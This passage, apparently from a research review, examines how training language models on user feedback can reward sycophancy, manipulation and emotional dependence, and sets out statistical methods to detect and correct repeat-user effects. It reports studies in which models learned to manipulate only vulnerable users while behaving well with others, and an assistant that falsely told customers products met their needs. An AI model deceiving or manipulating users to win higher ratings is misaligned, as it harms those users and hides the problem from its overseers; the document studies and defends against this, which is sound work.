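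Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

Training on user feedback can teach a model to manipulate only the users who respond well to it, because the model can treat users differently. Suppose that manipulation scores 1 point with the 2% of users who respond well to it and −1 with the other 98%, while an honest reply scores 0 with everyone. Manipulating everyone would score 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points per user on average, so training would discourage it. Manipulating only the vulnerable users would average 0.02 points, slightly more than honesty. Even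 if the model can't identify them perfectly, it gains on average by manipulating any user who is more likely than not to be vulnerable.

The majority's disapproval then does little to protect the minority, and a company that checks only average behaviour may not notice a problem. Repeat users may be easier to identify, because an assistant with memory has more information about them. But Williams and colleagues decided in advance that some simulated users would reward manipulation, so their simulations cannot show how many real users do, or whether heavy users are more likely to.

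### How much agreement people want

Experiments with real people suggest that many reward an AI for agreeing with them, at least at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 people in total. In one, participants read an AI's reply to a hypothetical personal conflict. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers randomly chose whether the AI took the participant's side.

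In both experiments, people rated the sycophantic AI's replies about 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. The replies also left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologize or make amends, but a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to favor such replies.

None of the personal traits that Cheng and colleagues measured, including how much people used AI, reliably changed these effects. The study therefore does not support the idea that heavy users especially like sycophancy, although a study this size could easily miss a modest difference. It also measured what people intended to do after one session, so despite its title it did not test whether anyone became dependent.

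The comparison may overstate how much people like agreement, because in the live conversations Cheng and colleagues told the non-sycophantic AI to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and unjustified. Some of the difference may come from a dislike of criticism. Including a neutral AI would have separated the effect of agreement from the effect of criticism.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared an ordinary level of sycophancy with a higher one. They gave 1,510 people in the United States ten decisions each, such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone or after talking with one of two chatbots. One chatbot was designed to resemble ordinary consumer products, and the other was instructed to make participants feel confident in their leaning.

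The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. With the extra instruction, 77% did. Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weak evidence that they were somewhat less inclined to choose it for a later conversation. The researchers carried out one of these choices for a random 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

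These results are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues if people like some agreement but dislike too much. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level users like best. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that engagement was highest at a moderate level of relationship-seeking. But the topics also differed. Someone deciding how to invest probably wants information, while someone describing a quarrel with a friend may want support, so people may prefer more agreement in personal conversations.

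Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people who used AI tools at least weekly rated the conversations 0.43 standard deviations more useful and 0.49 more enjoyable than everyone else did. The researchers had set up the chatbots for the experiment, so long familiarity with them can't explain the gap. People who like chatbots probably use them more, and practice with other AI tools may have taught frequent users to get better answers. If frequent users simply rate everything higher, that wouldn't affect which reply they choose when comparing several.

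### Where preference data favors agreement

People choosing between replies do favor agreement, but unevenly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three collections of human preferences. HH-RLHF contains judgments by Anthropic's crowd workers, and Community Alignment contains judgments by annotators in five countries. Chatbot Arena is the closest of the three to live feedback, because visitors to a public website vote on replies to their own questions.

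A language model assessed how strongly each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. On a test set, its labels for whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of human judges 92% of the time. The researchers then took the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The table gives the difference in percentage points.

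| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference is for agreement with valid claims, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues reject the idea that human feedback generally teaches models to flatter. But the largest figure in the table is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena. People who ask whether they were right to treat someone badly seem to prefer being told that they were, much as participants did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues.

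The collections differ in the claims users made as well as in who judged the replies. The two replies in Chatbot Arena also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may be better in other ways. The researchers did not compare frequent with occasional voters, so it is unclear whether repeat users account for any of the preference for agreeable replies.

Even a weak preference in the data can have a large effect on an assistant, because training can magnify a small difference in reward scores. But reward models also learn from accuracy, safety and many other qualities, which may be why Anthropic's preference model did not clearly favor disempowering replies.

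Replacing users with AI judges would not necessarily remove the pressure toward sycophancy. In another experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy and social harmony, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophantic replies. They trained a small model with grading instructions that either emphasized or played down these values. Emphasizing them raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points relative to playing them down.

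Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points when the researchers placed a profile of the user directly before the question. Earlier conversations that revealed a personality also raised it, even when they were with a different user, while long analytical text on other subjects slightly lowered it. Assistants with memory have this kind of information mainly about repeat users, who may therefore get more inappropriate agreement than first-time users of the same model. The two groups could then rate the model differently even if they had identical tastes.

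## How to detect a repeat-user effect in feedback data

A company can start looking for a repeat-user effect by storing with each rating how long the person has used the assistant and how much. Its account records usually contain both. Stronger tests take more work, because the company has to follow the same people for months, show them the same replies, or control when they get access.

### Tables by tenure and sign-up date

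Each rating also needs a record of its date, the user's sign-up date, the type of task, the model version and whether the assistant could draw on earlier conversations. The number of sessions the user has had needs a separate entry, since someone who joined a year ago may have had three or a thousand.

The company can then build a cohort table, with a row for each calendar month and a column for each sign-up month. Averaging each person's ratings first keeps the people who rate most often from dominating a cell.

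Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2016), in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, made such a table for the average length of comments on Reddit, grouping people by the year of their first post. These are some of its rows and columns:

| Year | Joined 2008 | Joined 2010 | Joined 2012 | All users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 198 | – | – | 204 |
| 2010 | 204 | 184 | – | 193 |
| 2012 | 221 | 197 | 167 | 178 |
| 2014 | 229 | 204 | 172 | 176 |

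The average comment length fell overall even though every group's comments grew longer, because later joiners wrote shorter comments from the start and their numbers kept growing. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

A single row can also make an existing difference between groups look like an effect of experience. In 2014, average comment length was 57 higher for people who had joined in 2008 than for people who had joined in 2012, but the two groups had already differed by 31 in their first years.

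Barbosa and colleagues also divided each group by how long its members stayed. Individuals did not post more over time, but the average number of posts per active user rose with tenure because people who posted little left early. People who wrote long comments also tended to leave sooner, so departures can't explain why the remaining users' comments grew longer.

Dividing ratings the same way would also help. If people who are still active after six months gave higher ratings in their first week than people who had left by then, the difference is a selection effect. The table can't show the opinions of people who never rate anything, and it leaves one ambiguity that more data of the same kind won't resolve.

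### Why logs alone can't isolate tenure

Tenure is the current date minus the sign-up date, so anyone who knows two of the three knows the third. Demographers have the same problem with age, calendar year and year of birth. Suppose a company fits a straight-line model:

rating = a + b × tenure + c × date + d × sign-up date

Adding any number to b and d and subtracting the same number from c leaves every prediction unchanged, so the data can't determine which set of slopes is right. *An Assessment and Extension of the Mechanism-Based Approach* (Bijlsma, Daniel and colleagues, 2017) explains this problem for age, period and cohort.

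For example, users might give an average rating of 60 in their first month, 61 in their second and 62 in their third, whenever they joined. This could be because people like the assistant one point more with each month of use. But the table would look the same if the assistant improved by one point a month and each month's new users were one point harder to please than the previous month's.

Only the linear parts of the three effects are confounded in this way. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* notes that the nonlinear parts are easy to separate. An analyst can therefore use logs to distinguish a jump that affects everyone on one date, as in the Netflix ratings of 2004, from a novelty effect that wears off in each person's second week. Logs are much less useful for identifying the cause of a slow drift.

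To estimate the slopes, the company has to make an assumption. *The unrealized potential*, a review of these methods, describes a common one, which is that two neighbouring groups have the same effect. For example, the company might assume that people who joined in January are as generous as people who joined in February. Bijlsma and colleagues call such technical constraints arbitrary, and the accuracy of the estimated slopes depends on the assumption.

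Bijlsma and colleagues examine an alternative that relies on mechanisms. If the calendar date affects ratings only through things the company records, such as the model version and the app's design, those records can replace the date in the model. The estimates will be biased if the list of mechanisms is incomplete, and they think a complete list is unlikely in practice. For example, a competitor's new model could raise everyone's standards without appearing in the company's logs. Another problem arises if long-standing users get new versions first, because the version then depends on tenure as well as date.

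### Comparing each person with themselves

A mixed-effects model estimates an average trend while letting each person have their own starting level and their own trend. One suitable version is:

rating = β₀ + u + (β₁ + v) × (tenure − own average tenure) + β₂ × own average tenure + error

In this model, u is how generously a person usually rates, and v is how far their trend departs from the typical one. "Own average tenure" is the person's average tenure across all the ratings they gave. β₁ is the slope of interest, the average change in a person's ratings for each extra month of use. β₂ accounts for differences between people who rate early in their use and people who rate late, which would otherwise bias β₁. The company can add terms for the task and the model version.

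In the earlier example of enthusiasts and sceptics, this model would give a β₁ of −5, even though the average rating rose. Kirk and colleagues used the same type of model, with a separate level and trend for each participant, to estimate how engagement changed from session to session.

β₁ still has weaknesses. A person's sign-up date never changes, so each extra month of tenure is also a month on the calendar, and β₁ combines the two. A straight line can also miss a steep early fall, which a separate term for the first few sessions would catch. People who leave after one rating tell the company nothing about β₁, and those whose opinions fall fastest probably give the fewest ratings before they go. Checking whether ratings drop shortly before people leave would show how serious this is.

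The replies differ as well. Someone who asks harder questions after six months may give lower ratings without having become any stricter.

### Judging the same replies again

The company can remove that last problem by asking a panel of users to judge a fixed set of replies on their first day, after one month and after three months. Pairs of replies are more useful than single replies, because most reward models learn from choices between replies. The company should pay panel members to keep judging even if they stop using the assistant, or the panel will lose its dissatisfied members.

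This would test whether choices between replies change along with ratings, which much of the argument about habituation assumes. If so, the panel should choose warmer replies less often after a month.

Panel members may remember their earlier answers, so the company should prepare several equivalent sets of pairs and give them to different people in different orders. Each time, it should also have new users judge the same pairs. If the panel's choices change over three months but each group of new users chooses much as the previous one did, a change in public taste is unlikely to be the cause.

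Panel members would be reading conversations written for someone else, so they might still choose a reply with a compliment they would find tiresome in their own tenth conversation of the week. The fixed replies also leave out anything an assistant would have remembered about a repeat user.

### Randomly delaying access

The strongest test is a randomized experiment. The company recruits people who have never used the assistant, gives a randomly chosen half access now and makes the other half wait three months. It keeps the model unchanged throughout. On the day the second group gets access, both groups have a session with the model, with memory switched off, and rate it.

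Both groups rate on the same date, and because the company assigned start dates at random, those dates are unrelated to what sort of person each user is. The effect of tenure can therefore be separated from the effects of date and sign-up. Kirk and colleagues' comparison of a month of conversations with a single session lacked this random assignment. Like Google's experiments with ads, the design compares experienced and inexperienced users when both see the same thing.

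The company has to seek ratings from everyone it assigned, including people who gave up after a week, because dropping them would reintroduce selection bias. People who are waiting may use a competitor's assistant, which would shrink the difference. Keeping a model unchanged for three months is also difficult for a company that releases updates every few weeks, and the result applies only to that model.

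Random delay measures how use changes people, but it doesn't measure how people who choose to stay differ from those who leave. To measure that difference, the company still needs to compare the two groups' first-week ratings.

Such an experiment needs more people than many chatbot studies have had. For a comparison of two group averages, the usual formula is:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / gap)²

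The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of reporting a gap that doesn't exist, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Assuming ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 3-point gap takes 2 × 7.84 × 44.4, or about 700 people per group. Three points is roughly how much ratings of the warmer versions fell over Kirk and colleagues' trial. Detecting a 1.5-point gap takes four times as many people, about 2,800 per group. If one person in ten doesn't give a final rating, the company would need to start with nearly 780 per group to detect the 3-point gap.

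These are numbers of users, not ratings. Twenty ratings from each of 35 users are a poor substitute for one rating from each of 700 users, because one person's ratings resemble each other.

The company could test whether warm replies have a smaller lead over plain ones among experienced users than among new users. If each person saw only one kind of reply, the test would need four groups, with one group of new users and one of experienced users for each kind. Detecting a 3-point difference in the lead would then take about 5,600 people in total. Having each person judge both kinds would reduce that number considerably.

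Comparing each person's early and late ratings requires even fewer people. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.6, about 280 people are enough to detect a 3-point change. But without a comparison group, researchers can't tell whether the change came from repeated use or from something else that changed over the same period.

### Training a reward model on each group

A difference in ratings matters for training only if a reward model learns it. To check, the company can train one reward model on comparisons by first-time users and another on comparisons by heavy users, for instance the top tenth by active days.

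The two sets of comparisons should match in size, topics, dates and model versions, with a limit on how many come from any one person. Otherwise the model trained on heavy users' comparisons might differ only because its data included more programming questions. Matching topics isolates differences in taste, but it also removes any effect heavy users have by asking about different things. Repeating the test with each group's natural mix of topics would show the combined effect of taste and topic.

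Both reward models should also start from the same language model. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often reward models that had favored a correct answer stopped favoring it when a user suggested a wrong one. On mathematics questions, this happened in 60% of cases with a small model and 25% with a larger one in the same series. A gap that large could easily hide the raters' influence.

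Standard reward models can hide disagreement between annotators, which is another reason to train separate models for first-time and heavy users. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these models score the two replies in a pair about as far apart when annotators disagree as when they agree, even after training on every annotator's choice. A pooled model can therefore score one reply well above the other even if first-time and heavy users disagree about which is better.

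The company then needs pairs of replies that differ in one respect, such as warmth. Asking a language model to make a reply warmer may also change its length or vocabulary. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, reduced this problem by having a language model add a feature to a reply, then rewrite the result to remove it. Comparing the two rewritten versions is fairer than comparing one of them with the original, because the model has rewritten both.

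For each feature, they calculated two rates:

skew = share of pairs in which the model prefers the reply with more of the feature

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model disagrees with the majority of human judges

They tested five features on 100 questions each, with three human judgments per pair of replies. Reward models scored the more sycophantic reply higher about as often as people preferred it, but disagreed with the human majority on many individual pairs. General-purpose language models used as judges chose the more sycophantic reply roughly 75 to 85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time. A company that used such a judge in place of its users would therefore greatly overestimate how often they prefer sycophantic replies.

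To measure the effect of repeat use, the company should subtract the skew of the first-time users' reward model from that of the heavy users' model. If the heavy users' model scores the warmer reply higher in 62% of pairs and the first-time users' model does so in 55%, the difference is 7 percentage points. Two reward models can differ by chance, so the company should also reassign people at random to two groups of the same sizes as the originals, retrain both models, and repeat this perhaps 20 times. If the models from these random splits never differ by more than 3 points, the 7-point difference is probably real. Members of each original group should also judge the pairs, to confirm that their group's model reflects their preferences.

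Skew counts only which reply wins. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* also measures by how much. For each prompt, it calculates the gap between the average score of replies that agree with a user's mistake and the average score of replies that correct it. The company can use the Bradley-Terry formula to convert such gaps into predicted choices. A reward model trained on less consistent choices will have smaller gaps for every quality, so the company should also compare the gaps for an unrelated quality, such as accuracy.

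Some reward models score each reply on a list of named traits and add up the weighted scores, so researchers can see directly how much each trait counts. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fitted one to an AI model's preferences under Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Sycophancy received a positive weight even though the constitution discourages it. Researchers could fit one such model to repeat users' choices and another to first-time users' choices, then compare the weights for sycophancy. This method would not detect a preference for any trait missing from the list.

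The company could also repeat the best-of-N test by Sharma and colleagues with both reward models, to see whether stronger training widens the difference.

### Where the test replies could come from

Several recent benchmarks score assistants on behaviour that might foster dependence. They don't score reward models, but a company could turn their prompts and definitions into matched pairs.

*INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) is the most convenient starting point. It defines 31 ways people treat a chatbot as a companion, based on 53 detailed Reddit posts, and includes 368 prompts that language models generated from those definitions. Some of its labels are for replies that encourage companionship, for example by claiming feelings, flattering the user or presenting the AI as better than people. Others are for replies that keep a boundary, for example by suggesting that the user talk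 to a friend or a professional.

Encouraging traits were more common than boundary-keeping ones in all four models tested: Gemma-3, Phi-4, o3-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Longer replies were more likely to receive at least one label, so the replies in each matched pair should be the same length.

Each INTIMA prompt is a single message, while attachment usually develops over many. In *CoMPASS*, Singh, Keavney and colleagues (2026) had a language model play four users who grew steadily more attached over up to 12 turns. A judge scored every reply on several signals, from 0 for keeping a boundary to 3 for actively encouraging the attachment. Across 800 conversations, average scores ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older version of Grok.

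The main judge was a Claude model, which might have favored Claude models, but a second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight assistants almost identically. However, the highest score was 7.1 times the lowest with the Claude judge and only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether each kind of user pressure raised the corresponding score, and found a reliable rise in 22 of 24 cases with the Claude judge but only 12 with GPT-5.2. The rankings are therefore more trustworthy than the effect sizes.

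Models from the same company tended to score alike regardless of size, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign that later training shapes this behaviour. User feedback could explain the pattern, but so could a company deliberately choosing its models' personality.

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. On the benchmark's 15 measures of emotional dependence, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 62.8% of conversations but avoided the undesirable ones in only 35.0%. Models did worse than that on three of the four related behaviours below:

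| Undesirable behaviour | Conversations in which models avoided it |
|---|---|
| Inviting the user to return or keep talking | 1.7% |
| Pet names and endearments | 13.3% |
| Encouraging social isolation | 23.3% |
| Excessive flattery and praise | 36.7% |

Each figure is based on 60 conversations, so the first means that models avoided the behaviour in one conversation. Expert reviewers thought that the simulated users put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of a sample of conversations, so these rates don't describe everyday use. When the AI judge assessed the same conversations three times, it reached the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them.

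A reply can be warm without encouraging dependence. *CompanionBench* (2026) tries to separate useful emotional support from a performance of warmth, and models built for role-play ranked near the bottom despite being the most immersive. Test pairs that compare a warm reply with a plain one should therefore give the same advice in both. A separate set of pairs should compare replies that encourage the user to seek other help with replies that don't. If a reward model trained on heavy users' feedback scored that encouragement lower than one trained on first-time users' feedback, that would be more worrying than if it scored friendliness higher.

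### An alarm for return visits

Reward models can miss a problem that appears only in how people behave over months, so the company should also watch for people who return more often but enjoy the assistant less or find it less useful.

More frequent visits aren't a problem by themselves. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) defines emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support, which can be harmless. It uses "overreliance" only for reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. Visit counts capture at most the increase in intensity.

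The company could estimate the trends in each person's ratings and weekly visits over eight weeks or more, and should ignore tiny changes. The ratings should come from questions shown at random times, because people who volunteer ratings choose when to do so.

Some overlap will occur by chance. If visits rise for 40% of users and enjoyment falls for 30%, 12% will show both changes even if the two are unrelated. The company should therefore compare the share of users who show both changes between randomly assigned versions of the assistant, and respond if the shares differ. Detecting a difference between 12% with the old version and 15% with the new one would take about 2,000 people per group.

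Even a real difference would have innocent explanations. Someone with a deadline may use an assistant more and become frustrated with it. Someone who enjoys the assistant less but finds it just as useful may simply need it for work. Researchers could follow up by asking people whether they have tried to cut back, still turn to friends, and would miss the assistant. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people who felt sadder when conversations ended also expressed more interest in future AI companionship.

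### What tracking costs in privacy

The cheapest tests need little personal information. The company can label each rating with a broad range, such as "one to three months" or "top tenth by use", and then delete the user's identity. These labels are enough to build a cohort table and train separate reward models, provided that the company limits or averages each person's ratings before deleting their identity. But a rare combination of sign-up date, country and amount of use can still identify someone. Hicke and Tomlinson removed personal details from conversations and reported only figures that covered more than 200 users.

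Following one person over time requires a lasting identifier. Phang and colleagues linked survey answers and conversations to internal user IDs, but they used automated classifiers to categorize the conversations and kept only the categories. This protects the text but still leaves a record that a particular account often seeks emotional support, which may be more sensitive than most of what the person typed.

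The alarm would be the most intrusive of these tests if the company used it to label individuals as dependent. The company can avoid this by calculating the trends automatically, keeping only group totals and deleting individual results. It can ask for explicit consent for the panel and the delayed-access experiment. People who agree to months of tracking may be more trusting or less concerned about privacy than other users, so the group with the best data may not be typical of the people whose feedback trains the model.

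## How to correct for a repeat-user effect in training

The correction depends on what causes the effect. If a few heavy users supply most of the comparisons, a company can limit the total weight of each person's comparisons. This limit doesn't correct for the absence of users who never rate anything, and no weighting scheme can undo changes the assistant has caused in what people want.

### Caps and weights for each person

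In the earlier example, ten heavy users made 200 of the 290 comparisons, so the warmer reply won 60.7% of the total even though most people usually chose the plainer one. If the company keeps at most three randomly chosen comparisons per person, the heavy users contribute 30. The warmer reply then wins about 21 of those and 36 of the light users' 90, or about 47.5% of the remaining 120, so the plainer reply gets the higher score.

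The company could instead keep every comparison and divide its weight by n, the total number that the same person made:

loss = − sum over all comparisons of (1 / n) × log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

Each person now has one vote in all, and the warmer reply's share falls to 43%. The estimate also becomes less precise, because 200 of the comparisons count for very little. The usual measure of this loss, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size:

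effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The light users' 90 comparisons each have a weight of 1, and the heavy users' 200 each have a weight of 0.05. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 90.5, so the effective sample size is 100² / 90.5, or about 110.

| Rule | Warmer reply's share | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 60.7% | 290 |
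| At most five comparisons per person | 50.7% | 140 |
| At most three comparisons per person | 47.5% | 120 |
| Equal weight per person | 43.0% | 110 |

Equal weighting loses less precision than the table suggests, because Kish's formula treats every comparison as independent, while one person's choices resemble each other. If any two choices by the same person have a correlation of 0.1, the original 290 comparisons carry as much information as about 126 independent ones, and equal weighting reduces that number to about 109.

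The size of the cap can determine which reply wins, so the company should choose it before seeing the results. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the reward model. A cap also limits how much one account can do this, but it doesn't limit someone with many accounts.

Collecting feedback from more people avoids much of the trade-off between fairness and precision. For WildReward, Peng and colleagues built two series of data sets of matching sizes, one with ten times as many distinct users as the other. At every size, the reward models trained on more users did better on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two replies a higher score. The additional users probably also brought more varied requests, so the result doesn't show that varied tastes helped. RM-Bench also has an intended right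 answer for each pair, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model reflects the typical user's taste for warmth.

Collecting feedback from more users doesn't correct a mistake in how the company interprets their behaviour. Peng and colleagues counted a relevant follow-up question as a mildly positive sign. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral messages as positive because the same user had shown approval within two turns on a similar subject. In a spot check of 20 cases, this reasoning held for 90%, and the extra examples improved the reward model on most kinds of task. But in a conversation about loneliness, a follow-up question may reflect the user's attachment more than the quality of the answer.

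### People who rarely leave ratings

Caps limit the people who rate most but don't restore the opinions of people who rate little. A method called inverse-propensity weighting tries to do that by counting each rating more heavily the less likely it was to appear:

estimated average = (1 / N) × sum over rated replies of (rating / p)

N is the number of replies shown, including unrated ones, and p is the probability that a given reply is rated. A developer can apply the same 1/p weights to a reward model's loss.

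Suppose an assistant shows 1,000 replies to first-time users and 1,000 to repeat users. First-time users like 60% of their replies and rate 2%, while repeat users like 80% and rate 10%. If each group chooses which replies to rate at random, the company receives 12 thumbs-up out of 20 ratings from first-time users and 80 out of 100 from repeat users. The raw approval rate is 77%, although users like only 70% of the replies. Because first-time users rate one reply in 50 and repeat users one in 10, the company can correct the rate by counting each first-time user's rating 50 times and each repeat user's rating 10 times. This gives 600 + 800 = 1,400 approvals out of 2,000, or 70%.

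The method fails if the company's records don't capture why people choose to rate. Suppose first-time users like 60% of replies, and rate 3% of those they like and 0.5% of those they dislike. From 1,000 replies, the company receives 18 thumbs-up and two thumbs-down. It sees the same 2% rating rate as before, counts each rating 50 times, and estimates 90% approval instead of 60%. The company couldn't detect this error from the ratings alone. Yahoo's radio listeners were likewise far more likely to rate songs they loved.

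Even when the company has the right records, p is hard to estimate. According to *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025), recommender systems often use a simple rule based on an item's popularity. The corrected results depend heavily on how accurate these estimates are, and the weights add a lot of random variation. A reply with a 0.1% chance of a reaction, about the rate of Love reactions at Meta, would get a weight of 1,000, so a few accidental taps could distort the result. Developers can cap the weights, for instance at 100, but then the quietest users count for too little again.

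Implicit feedback, such as copying an answer, is harder to correct. Wang and colleagues explain that the standard methods fail on it. Methods that learn from only positive examples often assume that those examples are a fair sample, while methods that correct for an unfair sample need explicit positive and negative judgments.

It is more reliable to ask for ratings on a random sample of replies, so that the company sets the probability of asking. The company would still have to account for people who ignore the request. Weighting also can't make up for people who have left, because they have no chance of rating a current reply. To include them, the company needs ratings from their first sessions or a survey of people who stop using the assistant.

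### Reward models that allow for disagreement

Weights decide whose taste has more influence on a reward model's single score. A developer can also let the score vary with the rater:

P(user u prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + t_u × (w(A) − w(B)))))

Here w is how warm a reply is, and t_u is how much more user u values warmth than the shared score r implies. The new term has to depend on a difference between the replies, because a user's general generosity affects both scores equally and cancels out.

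In the example, light users chose the warmer reply 40% of the time, which puts its score 0.41 points below the plainer reply's. Heavy users chose it 70% of the time, which puts its score 0.85 points above. A model with a term for each group can fit both figures, but the standard model gives a single lead of 0.43 points, which matches neither group. Estimating a separate term for every person would be much harder, since most people in the example made only one comparison.

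The developer must still decide which score to train the assistant on. Using each group's own score would make the assistant warmer with heavy users. They might well like that, but if heavy use had created their taste for warmth, training would reinforce it. Averaging the two scores, weighted by the number of people in each group, gives about −0.28, nearly the same as the score from giving each person one vote.

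The company may not know what divides its raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed distributional preference learning for such cases. Their reward model gives each reply a range of scores, described by a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The probability that someone prefers A to B is then

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If A leads by 1 point on average and the combined spread is also 1, people choose A 84% of the time. If the spread is 3, they choose it only 63% of the time. During training, the model learns a wide spread for replies that divide raters.

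A summary figure shows how much disagreement remains unexplained:

r² = variance of μ across replies / (variance of μ across replies + average σ²)

The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They found an r² of 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, but only 0.53 when they mixed the two without labels. A company could likewise check whether r² falls when it combines first-time and heavy users' comparisons.

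The spread of scores also allows a cautious form of training, which scores each reply near the bottom of its range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the mixed data gave the harmful answer the higher score 25.1% of the time. The two versions of their method did so 30.5% and 32.1% of the time with average scores, but 20.3% and 13.4% with cautious scores. The cautious scores were about 2 percentage points less accurate than the standard model on ordinary questions of helpfulness.

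Cautious scoring would steer an assistant away from a manner that some users love and others dislike. It would also penalise a reply that most users find irrelevant but a few badly need, such as information about a grant for poorer students. The method can detect that raters disagree but can't determine which of them is right. Raters who submit many comparisons would also still have more influence than others unless the company applies caps or weights.

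### Feedback after the consequences

People who rate a reply immediately have to guess how useful it will be, and an assistant can influence that guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a simulated shopping assistant that had the prices and features of three products, which customers had to ask about. A language model played the customers and judged which of two conversations was better. As the researchers trained the assistant on these judgments, satisfaction rose but customers made worse purchases. In one case, the assistant claimed that two products had the resolution the customer needed when neither did.

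In their remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, the simulated customer first decides what to buy, a language model then simulates what happens, and the customer says which conversation was better after seeing the outcome. Exaggeration no longer helps the assistant, because it can raise a customer's hopes but doesn't change whether the product meets their needs. The researchers argue that this holds even if the simulation contains mistakes, as long as those mistakes don't depend on what the assistant said.

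They then tested both kinds of assistant on 200 people, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 after deciding. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements, and everyone rated the assistant again. The benefit score in the table is −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
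|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after deciding | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants received similar immediate ratings, even though one of them regularly misled people. The study is good evidence for delaying judgments until the outcome is known, when that outcome is clear and arrives soon. But attachment to a chatbot develops over months, and nobody has shown that a language model can simulate it accurately. Liang and colleagues say that a simple simulation may not be enough for complex situations that unfold in stages.

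The alternative is to wait for real outcomes. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose asking consenting users days or weeks later how things turned out. Companies would at first use the answers to evaluate models, and would train on them only once the questions had proved reliable. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking what a romantic interest's ambiguous behaviour means. Ratings of single replies never penalise the comforting answer that the other person is probably just busy, because it seems reasonable each time, but over several weeks such answers can delay an honest look at the relationship.

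Judging each whole series of conversations by how it ended would capture the harm, but it takes the most resources of the approaches that Anderson and colleagues consider. Training a model to predict the eventual outcome from an unfinished conversation takes fewer resources, although the model needs some real outcomes to learn from. Also, only some users answer follow-up questions, so the company would again have to correct for missing raters.

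### Inferring value from return visits

Return visits arrive without anyone having to answer a question, but people return out of impulse as well as because a product is valuable to them. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, tried to separate the two by assuming that the effects of impulse fade sooner. In their model, each past session temporarily raises the rate at which a user comes back:

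return rate = μ + sum over past sessions of (a × β₁ × exp(−β₁ × s) + b × β₂ × exp(−β₂ × s))

Here s is the time since a session and μ is the user's background rate. The number of extra visits a session triggers is a through impulse and b through lasting value. Both depend on what the user saw in that session. β₁ is larger than β₂, so the impulse part fades faster. The researchers mostly set β₁ to 4 and β₂ to 1. With those values, one unit of time after a session, the impulse part has fallen to about 2% of its initial strength and the value part to 37%.

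They proved that both parts can be worked out from enough data if certain conditions hold. One condition is that the content of a session doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which would be false for an assistant that remembers earlier conversations. In simulations, recommendations based on the estimated lasting value gave users as much value as possible. Recommendations based on total engagement gave roughly half as much, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. But one of these tests used more than a million sessions from a single simulated user. To get that much data, a company would have to pool many people's sessions and assume they behave alike.

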